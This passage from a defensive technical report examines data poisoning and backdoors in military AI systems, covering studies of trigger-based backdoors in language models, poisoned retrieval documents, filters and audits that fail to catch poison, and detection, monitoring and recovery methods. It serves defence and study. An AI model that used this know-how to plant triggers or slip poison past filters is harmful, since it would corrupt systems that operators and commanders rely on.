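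Ukraine runs a second secure environment, Brave1 Dataroom, which started with pictures of aerial targets such as Shahed drones. It is built on software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies use it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The operator has to keep these companies away from each other's code and models as well as from the raw data, and each company has to trust the host not to copy its work. An enclave could reduce the trust needed on both sides, but the host has physical control of the machines, which the attacks of 2025 exploited.

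## Finding poisoned data before and after training

Permissions and encryption keep outsiders away from the recogniser's training images, but a supplier or labeller who is allowed to add images can still add poisoned ones. Engineers can find these only by examining the images or the model trained on them. Poisoned images are harder to find when an attacker needs fewer of them.

### How little poison is enough

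*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether larger training datasets are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to assume so because they measured poison as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of a million, but a million in a dataset of a billion. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much as the smallest.

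The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

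People have since cited the figure of 250 documents for more than the experiment supports. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting government AI from tampering, is less careful and takes the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size.

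A more harmful behaviour seems to need much more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the bulk text from which a model first learns, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs computer commands. When 0.1% of the text was poison and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. With an artificial string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, which is still ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

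Later training removes some backdoors but not others. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived the same kind of training almost unchanged. An owner who adapts someone else's model therefore cannot rely on the adaptation to remove a backdoor.

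Adding clean data may even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on a set that included 500 poisoned images, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The classifier misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%. Their explanation is that when every example of a digit carries the patch, the model has no basis for linking the false label to the patch rather than to the digit itself, and that clean examples of the same digits provide one.

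In the quarantine procedure described earlier, the force should train trial models on the merged set. A trial model trained only on the web collector's delivery may show no backdoor, but merging that delivery with the force's own clean images could then create one.

None of these experiments tested a vehicle recogniser trained on a million images, so nobody knows its threshold. 250 images would be 0.02% of the dataset, but equal to 2.4% of the air-defence class.

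There is at least one reported case of data poisoning outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and that this text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

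### Why overall accuracy hides an attack on a rare class

Most teams judge a model by its accuracy on held-back images. If class c makes up a share β_c of the test set and the model gets a fraction a_c of that class right, overall accuracy is

A = Σ β_c a_c

If an attack reduces the accuracy on one class, a_c, to zero and leaves the other classes alone, overall accuracy A falls by β_c a_c, where β_c is that class's share of the test set. The fall cannot exceed β_c. For air-defence vehicles, β_c is 1% if the test set has the same mix as the dataset, so the recogniser in the earlier example could misidentify all of them and still score 99%.

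Dahme, whose experiment on vehicle sounds appeared earlier, derives this bound and calls such attacks "provably invisible" to overall accuracy, which is too strong. If the force holds back a tenth of its images, the test set has about 104,858, and random sampling error at 95% accuracy is 0.07 percentage points. A fall of one point would stand out clearly against a trustworthy earlier score. But a new recogniser has no earlier score, and an old one's score may move by a point without any poisoning whenever the team adds images. Dahme also extends the argument to thermal cameras, radar and radio receivers, where a rare transmitter may account for less than 1% of recordings. The arithmetic applies to these sensors too, but Dahme tested only sound.

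Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals failures that overall accuracy can hide. About 1,049 of the held-back images show air-defence vehicles, and if the model names only 50 of them correctly, the score for that class will make the failure obvious. Averaging the class scores with equal weight also helps. With 20 vehicle types, complete failure on one type would lower that average by five percentage points, instead of lowering overall accuracy by one.

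Per-class testing catches mass relabelling but not a backdoor, because the test images do not carry the trigger. If labeller 208 also labelled the test set, air-defence vehicles marked "lorry" would count as correct when the model called them lorries. A per-class score can also hide failures on a small part of the class. If 20 of the 1,049 test images show the vehicle in snow, a model that fails on all 20 loses less than two percentage points of its air-defence score. The force should get people it trusts to relabel the test images for its most important vehicles, and report separate results for the conditions in which it expects to fight.

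### Looking through the data

The simplest search is for duplicates. A program shrinks each picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and records which squares are brighter than average. This gives a 64-bit code that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Two pictures whose codes differ in only a few bits are probably copies. Copies are suspicious when their labels differ or when one supplier has delivered many near-identical versions.

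Outlier checks look for pictures unlike the rest of their class. The program turns each picture into an embedding z, then measures its distance from the class average μ relative to the natural spread of the class, Σ:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

People then inspect the pictures with the largest d. This finds corrupted files and careless forgeries, but, like the pattern-based filter described earlier, it rejects unusual legitimate pictures and accepts carefully made poison.

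In a label audit, engineers check whether each label matches its image. They split the dataset into five parts, train a model on four, and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every image has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. They then review the images whose given label received a low probability. If labeller 208 has marked 2,800 air-defence vehicles as lorries, the other three-quarters of the class are still labelled correctly, so the models should give many of the false labels a low probability.

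The same audit can miss the painted-roof backdoor completely. The marked vehicles are spread over all five parts, so each model learns from the other four that a mark means "lorry" and predicts the false label for marked vehicles in the fifth. A person would see the mistake at once, so human reviewers are still necessary. Only one image in a hundred shows an air-defence vehicle, so reviewers should not pick images at random. They should draw from images that a model trained only on the force's most trusted images rates as possible air-defence vehicles, whatever their label. Because the provenance record names each labeller, reviewers can also compare error rates, and one labeller with 15 times the usual rate is a much stronger lead than any single wrong label.

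Two methods from 2018 examine the internal values of a model already trained on the suspect data. One of them, activation clustering, is based on the idea that the model processes a real lorry and a marked air-defence vehicle differently, even when it labels both "lorry". Engineers take all images labelled "lorry", record the activations (the intermediate values) in one of the model's last layers, and use a program to divide the images into two groups based on those values. A small, clearly separate group is worth inspecting because it may contain poisoned images, though it could also be harmless, such as lorries photographed at night.

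The other method, spectral signatures, looks for the direction in which a class varies most. If hᵢ is the list of activations for image i, μ their average and v that direction, each image gets the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

and engineers remove those with the highest scores. The method works if the poison itself causes the greatest variation. Suppose the widest natural variation among lorries, perhaps between day and night, has a standard deviation of one unit. If poison makes up a fraction ε of the class and sits Δ units away from the clean images, it adds a variance of about ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 5% poison, a typical level in early tests, the poison dominates once Δ passes 4.6. If the class has 300,000 images and 250 are poisoned, Δ must be about 35. A 2021 refinement, SPECTRE, first evens out the natural variation, which lowers the threshold, but small amounts of poison remain the hard case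 for all of these methods. The 250-document result makes that case the important one.

Influence estimates work backwards from a mistake. If the recogniser calls an air-defence vehicle a lorry, engineers want to know which training images taught it to. Work on this began with a formula from 2017 that estimates how the model would change without a given image. A cheaper approximation compares the direction in which each training image pushed the parameters with the direction that makes the mistake more likely:

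influence(i) ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(training image i) · ∇ℓ(mistake)

The sum runs over saved versions of the model from different points in training, η is the step size, and the loss for the mistake uses the wrong answer as its label. Engineers inspect images with large positive values first. For a model with 100 million parameters, storing one gradient per image would take over 400 terabytes, so engineers compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers, which reduces the total to about 17 gigabytes.

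Influence estimates are therefore useful for investigating a mistake that somebody has already found, but poor for screening. The force can also run a cruder test that doesn't require a known mistake, by training the recogniser three more times, leaving out a different supplier each time, and checking which answers change.

Monitoring the training run is not a substitute for checks before and after it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether the backdoor took hold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting point, and the training loss did not indicate whether the backdoor was taking hold.

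### Ten thousand false alarms

A filter that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If 250 of the recogniser's 1,048,576 images are poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will flag about 238 poisoned images and 10,483 clean ones.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 238 |
| Clean | 1,048,326 | about 10,483 |
| Total | 1,048,576 | about 10,721 |

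Only about 2% of the alarms are real, and reviewing all of them at a minute each takes about 179 hours. That is feasible once, but a reviewer who has just passed 50 harmless pictures in a row may well pass a poisoned one too, particularly if the change is invisible.

Real filters can wrongly flag much more than 1% of clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for collections of captioned images. In tests on poison-free collections, the filter removed between 5% and 10% of each single-source collection, and 20% of one that mixed sources in equal parts. Within the mixture, it removed 5.73% of one source and 41.42% of another. At overall rates of 5% to 20%, the recogniser's owner would face between 52,000 and 210,000 false alarms. The mixture is closer to the owner's case, because the recogniser's images come from three suppliers with different cameras.

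The owner could delete every flagged image without review. Losing 1% of the data usually does little harm, and about 12 poisoned images would remain, perhaps too few for the attack to work. But this would also delete 10,483 clean images, almost exactly the number in the air-defence class. A filter that treats rare things as suspicious could remove most of the examples the force cares about, damaging the model as an attacker would want. Engineers should count the flagged images by class and by supplier before deleting any.

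Provenance increases the share of alarms that are real. If the force has good reason to suspect only the web collector's 98,576 images, and all 250 poisoned images are among them, the same filter raises about 1,221 alarms, of which 19% are real. Across the whole dataset, requiring two filters to agree would raise the share to 68% if their errors were independent. They seldom are, because an unusual but unpoisoned photograph tends to trigger both filters.

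### Letting many models vote

Partition voting does not try to find the poison. It limits how much damage a given amount can do, and it gives a guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker chose the images. The standard version dates from 2020:

1. A program computes a hash of each image, without its label, and uses it to assign the image to one of k partitions.
2. Engineers train a separate model on each partition, with the randomness fixed.
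3. Each model votes on a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins.

Each added image lands in one partition, so it can change one model and therefore one vote. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The answer is safe against any r added images, or r changed labels, as long as

2r < n₁ − n₂

With 64 partitions, each model is trained on 16,384 images. If 55 models vote "air-defence vehicle" and nine vote "lorry", the answer is certified against 22 poisoned images, because switching 22 votes would still leave a majority of 33 to 31. Altering an existing image may change two partitions, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so each altered image counts as two poisoned images.

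Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned images requires a gap of at least 501 votes, so at least 501 models must all give the same answer. With 501 models, each would be trained on about 2,093 images, only 21 of which show an air-defence vehicle, so the models would recognise the vehicle poorly and rarely agree. Training them takes little more computing than training one model on all the data, but each new picture must then pass through all 501 models, which is impractical on a drone.

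The method is more useful against a whole supplier. Instead of spreading the web collector's images at random, the force could confine them to seven of the 64 partitions. Even if all 98,576 were poisoned, the collector would control only seven votes, far too few to overturn a gap of 46. The seven models would train on only one supplier's style of picture, so the vote would lose some accuracy. The certificate guarantees only that this much poison could not have changed the answer, which could still be wrong.

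### Searching the finished model

A force that receives a model without its training data can search only the model. The classic method, from 2019, looks for the trigger. For each class t, a program looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign ordinary pictures to that class:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), t) + λ|δ|

Here |δ| is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises larger changes. Making the model label any vehicle a "tank" might take a patch of 900 pixels. If "lorry" takes only 60, the model probably contains a shortcut to that label, and the patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

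The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. From 2020, teams received models and had to identify which ones had backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best results for trigger search in some of the rounds were as follows.

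| Models under test | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

The object detectors are the most similar to the recogniser, and the results on them are encouraging. One team's program scanned a detector in a few hundred seconds, whereas older methods took 50 hours on average. A small painted mark is also the kind of trigger these searches find best, because they rely on the trigger being small and always looking the same. They are worse at finding a trigger that changes the whole picture or resembles ordinary data, and one team showed that an attacker can train a backdoor specifically to defeat this kind of search.

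The other main approach, searching the parameters for statistical oddities without running the model, was faster. It worked best on small models when the team had similar clean models for comparison, and was much less effective on large models.

False alarms are a problem here too. Models trained on clean data also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". In clean object detectors, a search can find patches that fool the model more than half the time, while a reconstructed trigger for a real backdoor may work only 50–70% of the time. A positive result is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, but it does show a weakness that an enemy could use, and the owner should fix it whether or not someone planted it. Alarms are also less reliable when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of backdoored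 models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about 99% of the models it flags will be clean.

The perfect score for language models needs the most caution. The poisoned models in that round linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply, so detectors had something definite to search for. Investigators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. That is a small sample, and in a similar check on question-answering models scores typically fell by less than 0.05, so weak backdoors are not always harder to find. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that works unreliably. Reese and colleagues themselves describe large language models as a "security crisis" in which the traditional detection methods are obsolete, which fits poorly with a score of 1.00 but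 better with the later check.

TrojAI mostly did not cover filtering training data, so it gives the recogniser's owner good evidence about how to check a delivered model but almost none about how to check a delivered dataset.

### Poison that filters could not remove

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) describes a data-poisoning attack that can get past text filtering. A model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for a particular country, wrote ordinary, harmless-looking answers for use as fine-tuning data. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to express the preference, but other models trained on the rest still acquired it. The preference passed between models from different developers, which had not happened in earlier attacks of this type.

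The team then tried 11 defences on the data, some of which gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One filter was a language model that was told the target and the method, yet it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones. Having another model reword every answer did not reliably help either. Poor design does not fully explain the filters' failure, because the same kinds of filter caught several older attacks almost perfectly.

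The headline figure of 11 failed defences somewhat overstates the attack's strength. It appears to include a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. The team ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on embeddings from a general-purpose text model, but both methods were designed for the activations of the model trained on the data, so neither got a fair test. Some defences also partly worked. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped one of the four preferences. Rewording cut the attack's success rate for another preference from 78% to 24% in one of the models, though it raised the rate for a third. The team described the effect of rewording as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 24%.

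The attack also needs far more access than the 250-document one. Unless stated otherwise, the team trained only on poisoned answers, and success depended on their share of the training set. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, since both sets were 40% poisoned. This contradicts the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters, probably because learning a faint preference spread over thousands of answers differs from learning a fixed response to a fixed phrase. An outsider who slips a few pages into a web collection could not carry out this attack, but a contractor could, even unknowingly, by using one tampered model to write a planning assistant's whole fine-tuning set. The provenance record for synthetic data would show which answers to suspect, and the owner should also limit how much comes from one model.

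In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues conclude that owners should audit finished models and inspect their internal workings as well as filter data. Work by Clarke and colleagues independently supports that argument, because the same examples can be harmless in one training set and plant a backdoor in another, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the examples alone. But so far, the case for auditing language models rests more on the weakness of filters than on evidence that audits work. The audits in *Phantom Transfer* had mixed results. Asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the simple attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. An automated auditing program barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. When the team hid the preference behind a trigger, direct questions worked much less well.

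Banerjee and Aarne consider data and model auditing "significantly underdeveloped", and recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison advanced models with the government's backing. The recogniser's owner can run a similar exercise on a small scale. A tester independent of the data team adds 250 marked images to an isolated copy of the dataset, and the team runs its usual checks without knowing the mark. If the team finds 40, its checks have caught 16% of this kind of poison. Training a trial model on the copy then shows whether the remaining 210 are enough to plant a backdoor, and whether a trigger search can find it. The owner should repeat the exercise with different marks and fewer images, and destroy the trial models afterwards.

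## Detecting compromised data in operation and recovering from it

A recogniser that passed every test before deployment still takes in new pictures during operation, and an enemy can falsify them without touching the model. The planning assistant is similarly exposed through the documents people add to its store, and both systems can learn from false corrections. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that spoofed sensor data can cause a system to misidentify targets, and that corrupt or outdated data can affect decisions to use force even when a human is formally in control.

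### Valid signatures on false readings

Suppose an enemy transmitter imitates navigation satellites and shifts a drone's calculated position by five kilometres. The drone attaches the false position to its video and signs both with its own key. The ground station accepts the signature because the check confirms which device sent the data, not whether the position is correct.

Ships' tracking signals lack even that protection. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which has no signatures, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report a ship that does not exist. On 22 November 2026, some tracking platforms showed an Iranian supertanker named Khat Shekan ("Line Breaker"). By the next day, its reported position was past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights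 Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), the ship had no International Maritime Organization number, the identifier a vessel keeps for life, had no earlier voyages on record, and did not appear on several other tracking services. The platform MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was fake. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), which draws on other outlets, adds that satellite imagery showed no vessel making the reported movements.

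A more careful forger could have passed every check except the satellite one. gCaptain reports that tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have taken over the identities of demolished ships. Such an identity would come with a genuine number and a voyage history. AIS signals have also falsely placed warships. In June 2021 they showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol while harbour webcams showed it moored in Odesa.

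Independent sensors also help when a signal is missing. A tanker with its AIS switched off is still visible to radar and satellites (Sharma, 2026, *Dark Transits in Hormuz*).

A simple calculation shows the value of a second sensor. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a reported tanker exists. A satellite picture of the right place and time would show a real tanker 95% of the time, and would wrongly show one on empty sea 5% of the time. A picture with no tanker cuts the probability that it exists to 5%, and a second, independent picture with no tanker cuts it to 0.3%. Two satellite-navigation receivers on one drone would not give this benefit, because both would accept the same false signals.

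A drone can compare its satellite position x₁ with a position x₂ from its inertial unit, which estimates movement from acceleration and needs no outside signal. If the two have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the test is

r = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

With errors of 10 and 300 metres, a disagreement of 1,500 metres gives r = 5, far more than chance would explain. But inertial errors grow with time. If the error grows by 300 metres every ten minutes, a spoofer who shifts the satellite position at the same rate keeps r near 1 and never sets off an alarm. The drone therefore needs an occasional position fix from another source, such as matching its camera's view of a river bend to a stored map.

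### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

To mislead the planning assistant, an attacker needs a document that the search will fetch for a particular question and that the model will treat as true. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that adding just five false texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time.

Newer models are still vulnerable to a single false document. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) added one false passage of at most 100 words and compared five ways of writing it, using only questions that the system had answered correctly without the passage. The attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 29–91% of the time, depending on the passage style and question set. The paper also tested five defences on six of its eight models. The table gives the range of success rates across all attacks and question sets for two of those six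 models.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | Mistral-7B, a small open model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40–99% | 41–94% |
| Reword the question before searching | 34–99% | 32–95% |
| Instruct the model to be sceptical | 13–37% | 45–92% |
| Remove passages that cluster or conflict | 32–87% | 40–78% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 8–37% | 14–39% |
| Compare passages with the model's own knowledge | 4–12% | 19–86% |

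The last defence did best on GPT-5.2, but it suits public trivia much better than military questions because it relies on what the model learned in training. That training may have covered how many episodes a television series has, but not whether a particular bridge can carry a loaded fuel lorry. Voting doesn't need such knowledge, but it does need several documents on the subject. If the only report that mentions the bridge is false, voting cannot correct it.

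These percentages probably overstate how many people an attack would mislead, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same responses in two ways. On one set of 100 questions with a single poisoned passage, the wrong answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without TrustRAG, the cluster-and-conflict filter in the table. When a second model judged whether each response endorsed the wrong answer, the count was 35 without the filter and 11 with it. The filter may therefore be much better than the table suggests.

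Dahal and Xiong also found that a defensive instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence raised the model's endorsement of the wrong answer from 35% to 61%. This conflicts with the good results for sceptical instructions on GPT-5.2, perhaps because they used a small Llama model and different wording. A force should test any such instruction on its own model before relying on it.

Another problem with detectors of poisoned passages is that researchers often test them on passages that are unusually easy to catch. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that at least eight used poisoned passages containing the target question word for word. When they removed the repeated question from such passages, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations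 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice. *GuardRAG* (2026) does better by measuring the share of clean documents that its filter removes.

Detection also depends on how many passages are poisoned. One detector in Dahal and Xiong's tests stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that false passages written in varied styles were especially effective against defences that look for clusters or conflicts. The owner can't rely on software to separate true documents from false ones when a question is asked, so controlling who may add documents to the store matters more than any of these filters.

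### False corrections

An attacker can also corrupt the model through users' corrections, though more slowly, because these affect the next version of the model. If an enemy captures an operator's tablet and submits ten false "lorry" labels a day, it will supply 300 in a month, equal to nearly 3% of the recogniser's air-defence class. The force can limit how many corrections each account may contribute, in addition to using the quarantine and independent second labelling described earlier.

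Honest users can also corrupt the data by accepting the recogniser's answers without checking them. If the force then treats those answers as confirmed labels, the next model will learn the current one's mistakes. The force should train only on labels that somebody has checked independently.

### Measuring change

The NSA and its partners recommend monitoring inputs and outputs and comparing the distribution of live data with that of the training data. They don't prescribe a formula. A common choice is the population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit-scoring models. If qᵢ is the share of reference data in category i and pᵢ is the share of live data, then

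PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The recogniser's owner could apply it to the ground behind each vehicle. This example compares the reference set with a week of winter flights.

| Background | Reference | Live | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Bare earth | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Buildings | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Snow | 5% | 30% | 0.448 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.559 |

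Lenders commonly treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so 0.56 warrants action. Nearly all of it comes from snow, so engineers know to add snowy pictures. These thresholds are reliable only with enough data, because with only 20 live pictures, chance alone would produce an index of around 0.15.

The index can miss the most important failure. If the recogniser's reports of air-defence vehicles fall from 1% of all vehicles to 0.1%, the index rises by only about 0.02. A simple count is far more sensitive. At the usual 1%, the force would expect 20 air-defence vehicles among 2,000 vehicles in a week, and if sightings are independent, the chance of seeing two or fewer is less than one in a million. The enemy may have moved its vehicles, so a low count is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

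More measurements also mean more false alarms. Twenty daily measurements, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, will produce a false alarm about every five days, and operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms. The force could reserve urgent alarms for important vehicle types and review the rest weekly.

All these comparisons depend on the reference set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data. The force should sign the set and store it where the training team cannot write to it. When conditions change, the force should add a new reference set and keep the old one.

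Trusted test inputs check the model directly. Each day the system could insert 20 pictures of air-defence vehicles with known labels into the live stream. If the recogniser normally gets 5% wrong, an alarm set to sound at four or more errors in a day will sound falsely about once every two months. If the error rate rises to 30%, the same alarm has an 89% chance of sounding on the first day. The pictures should change often, so that an intruder can't learn to recognise them and make the model classify only those correctly.

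To test the camera, the force has to put a real vehicle in front of it, perhaps one of its own parked at a known position, because stored pictures bypass the camera. Neither this test nor one using stored pictures is likely to reveal a backdoor.

### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

After an alarm, someone has to decide whether the cause is hostile. The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. They reason that intruders often want to affect a model quickly and significantly.

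The rule works poorly against a patient attacker. In a 2009 study of network monitoring, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues described a "boiling frog" attack on a detector that regularly retrained on recent traffic. The attacker added a little junk traffic at first and more each week. The detector learned to treat the extra traffic as normal and later missed the kind of attack it was built to catch.

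A fixed reference set makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection by changing data gradually. Suppose an alarm sounds when some quantity rises by more than 10%. If the alarm compares each week with the last, an attacker who raises the quantity by 5% a week can double it in 15 weeks without being detected. An alarm that compares each week with the original reference will sound in the second week. However, genuine drift will also set it off, so the alarm alone can't show whether an attack caused the change.

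Abrupt changes are also often innocent. The agencies' own list of causes of drift includes a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, which happens instantly. War changes data even more. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from a British naval office that advises merchant shipping, reported 18 outbound and 21 inbound transits of the Strait of Hormuz in the week to 7 August. Each figure was about 4% of the average before the war began on 28 February. With a model trained on January's traffic, this drop would have triggered every alarm, even though nobody had tampered with the data.

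Those counts also show how real change and deception can mix. They come only from AIS signals, so they leave out ships that had switched off their transponders, and they include some that were sailing under false flags.

Base rates weaken the rule further. Suppose a system goes through 30 abrupt but innocent changes in a year, caused by weather, software updates and troop movements, and suffers two attacks, one abrupt and one gradual. Only one of the 31 abrupt changes is then an attack, and the rule would lead the owner to dismiss the gradual attack as drift.

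A better first step is to run the protected reference set through the live system. If the answers differ from before, the model, its software or its settings have changed, and comparing their hashes with the signed release will show which. If the answers are the same, the change is in the incoming data, and investigators can look for its cause.

| Evidence | Suggests an innocent change | Suggests an attack |
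|---|---|---|
| Other sensors | Radar, infrared and neighbouring drones show the same change | One feed or one kind of sensor disagrees with the rest |
| Records | Weather, an update or a deployment explains the timing | The change follows an unusual login or a new supplier's delivery |
| Errors | Spread over many vehicle types | Concentrated on a type the enemy wants to hide |
| Inspection on the ground | Confirms the new readings | Contradicts them |

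Any one of these can mislead. A decoy looks real on every ordinary camera in the area at once, though perhaps not on radar. An early snowfall might happen to affect mainly white-painted air-defence vehicles. Inspection gives the strongest evidence but is slow and sometimes dangerous.

### Recovering in order

Suppose the recogniser's score on trusted air-defence pictures falls from 95% to 70% on 12 June, just after the force deployed a new version, R5. The team would work through these steps.

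1. **Isolate.** Stop R5's results from reaching target lists, halt retraining, block new corrections and warn everyone else who runs R5.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the model, recent inputs, logs and the contents of the machine's memory, then hash and sign the copies before anyone starts repairs.
3. **Find the first bad entry.** The provenance ledger links R5 to its dataset. Comparing that dataset with the previous version leads investigators to 300 false corrections from one tablet, starting on 3 May. They then check everything the same tablet and user submitted earlier.
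4. **List affected models.** Following the records forward leads to R5, a copy that the ally has adapted, and any model trained on labels that R5 produced.
5. **Return to a verified version.** Restore R4, which the force trained before 3 May, along with the code and settings that went with it.
6. **Retrain or attempt removal.** Build a replacement without the false corrections.
7. **Retest.** Measure every vehicle type and search again for triggers. Include the pictures that exposed the fault, but don't rely on them alone.
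8. **Notify partners.** Send them the affected versions' hashes, the dates and the recommended action, within whatever deadline laws or contracts set.

The Australian centre advises keeping a registry of model versions that the owner has verified, tested and approved, which makes the fifth step much faster. The owner must choose a version from before the first bad entry, which may be much older than the first symptom. In this example the first symptom appeared 40 days after the first bad entry, so a force that kept backups for only 30 days would have no clean copy.

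To find compromised documents in a retrieval store, investigators start from a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes the question and the wrong answer, then checks the store's documents in small groups, in order of relevance. It stops when enough groups no longer produce that answer. It then scores each examined document on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and separates the high scorers from the rest.

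In the main tests, the tool wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean documents it examined and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones. Removing the flagged documents cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. The whole search took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors, even with 8.5 million documents in the store.

The tool works only after somebody notices the wrong answer, and a captain might not discover the error until reaching the bridge. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report errors honestly. A dishonest user could report a true answer as false to get the document behind it removed, so the force should quarantine flagged documents until a person has reviewed them.

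### Retraining compared with unlearning

Full retraining starts again from random parameters without the bad data. For the recogniser, a server processing 2,000 pictures a second would repeat the original training in under five hours. Retraining a large language model can take months, and a force that bought its model probably lacks the original data.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid this cost by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen examples. Some methods find the parameters that matter most for those examples and weaken them. Others briefly train the model to get the examples wrong.

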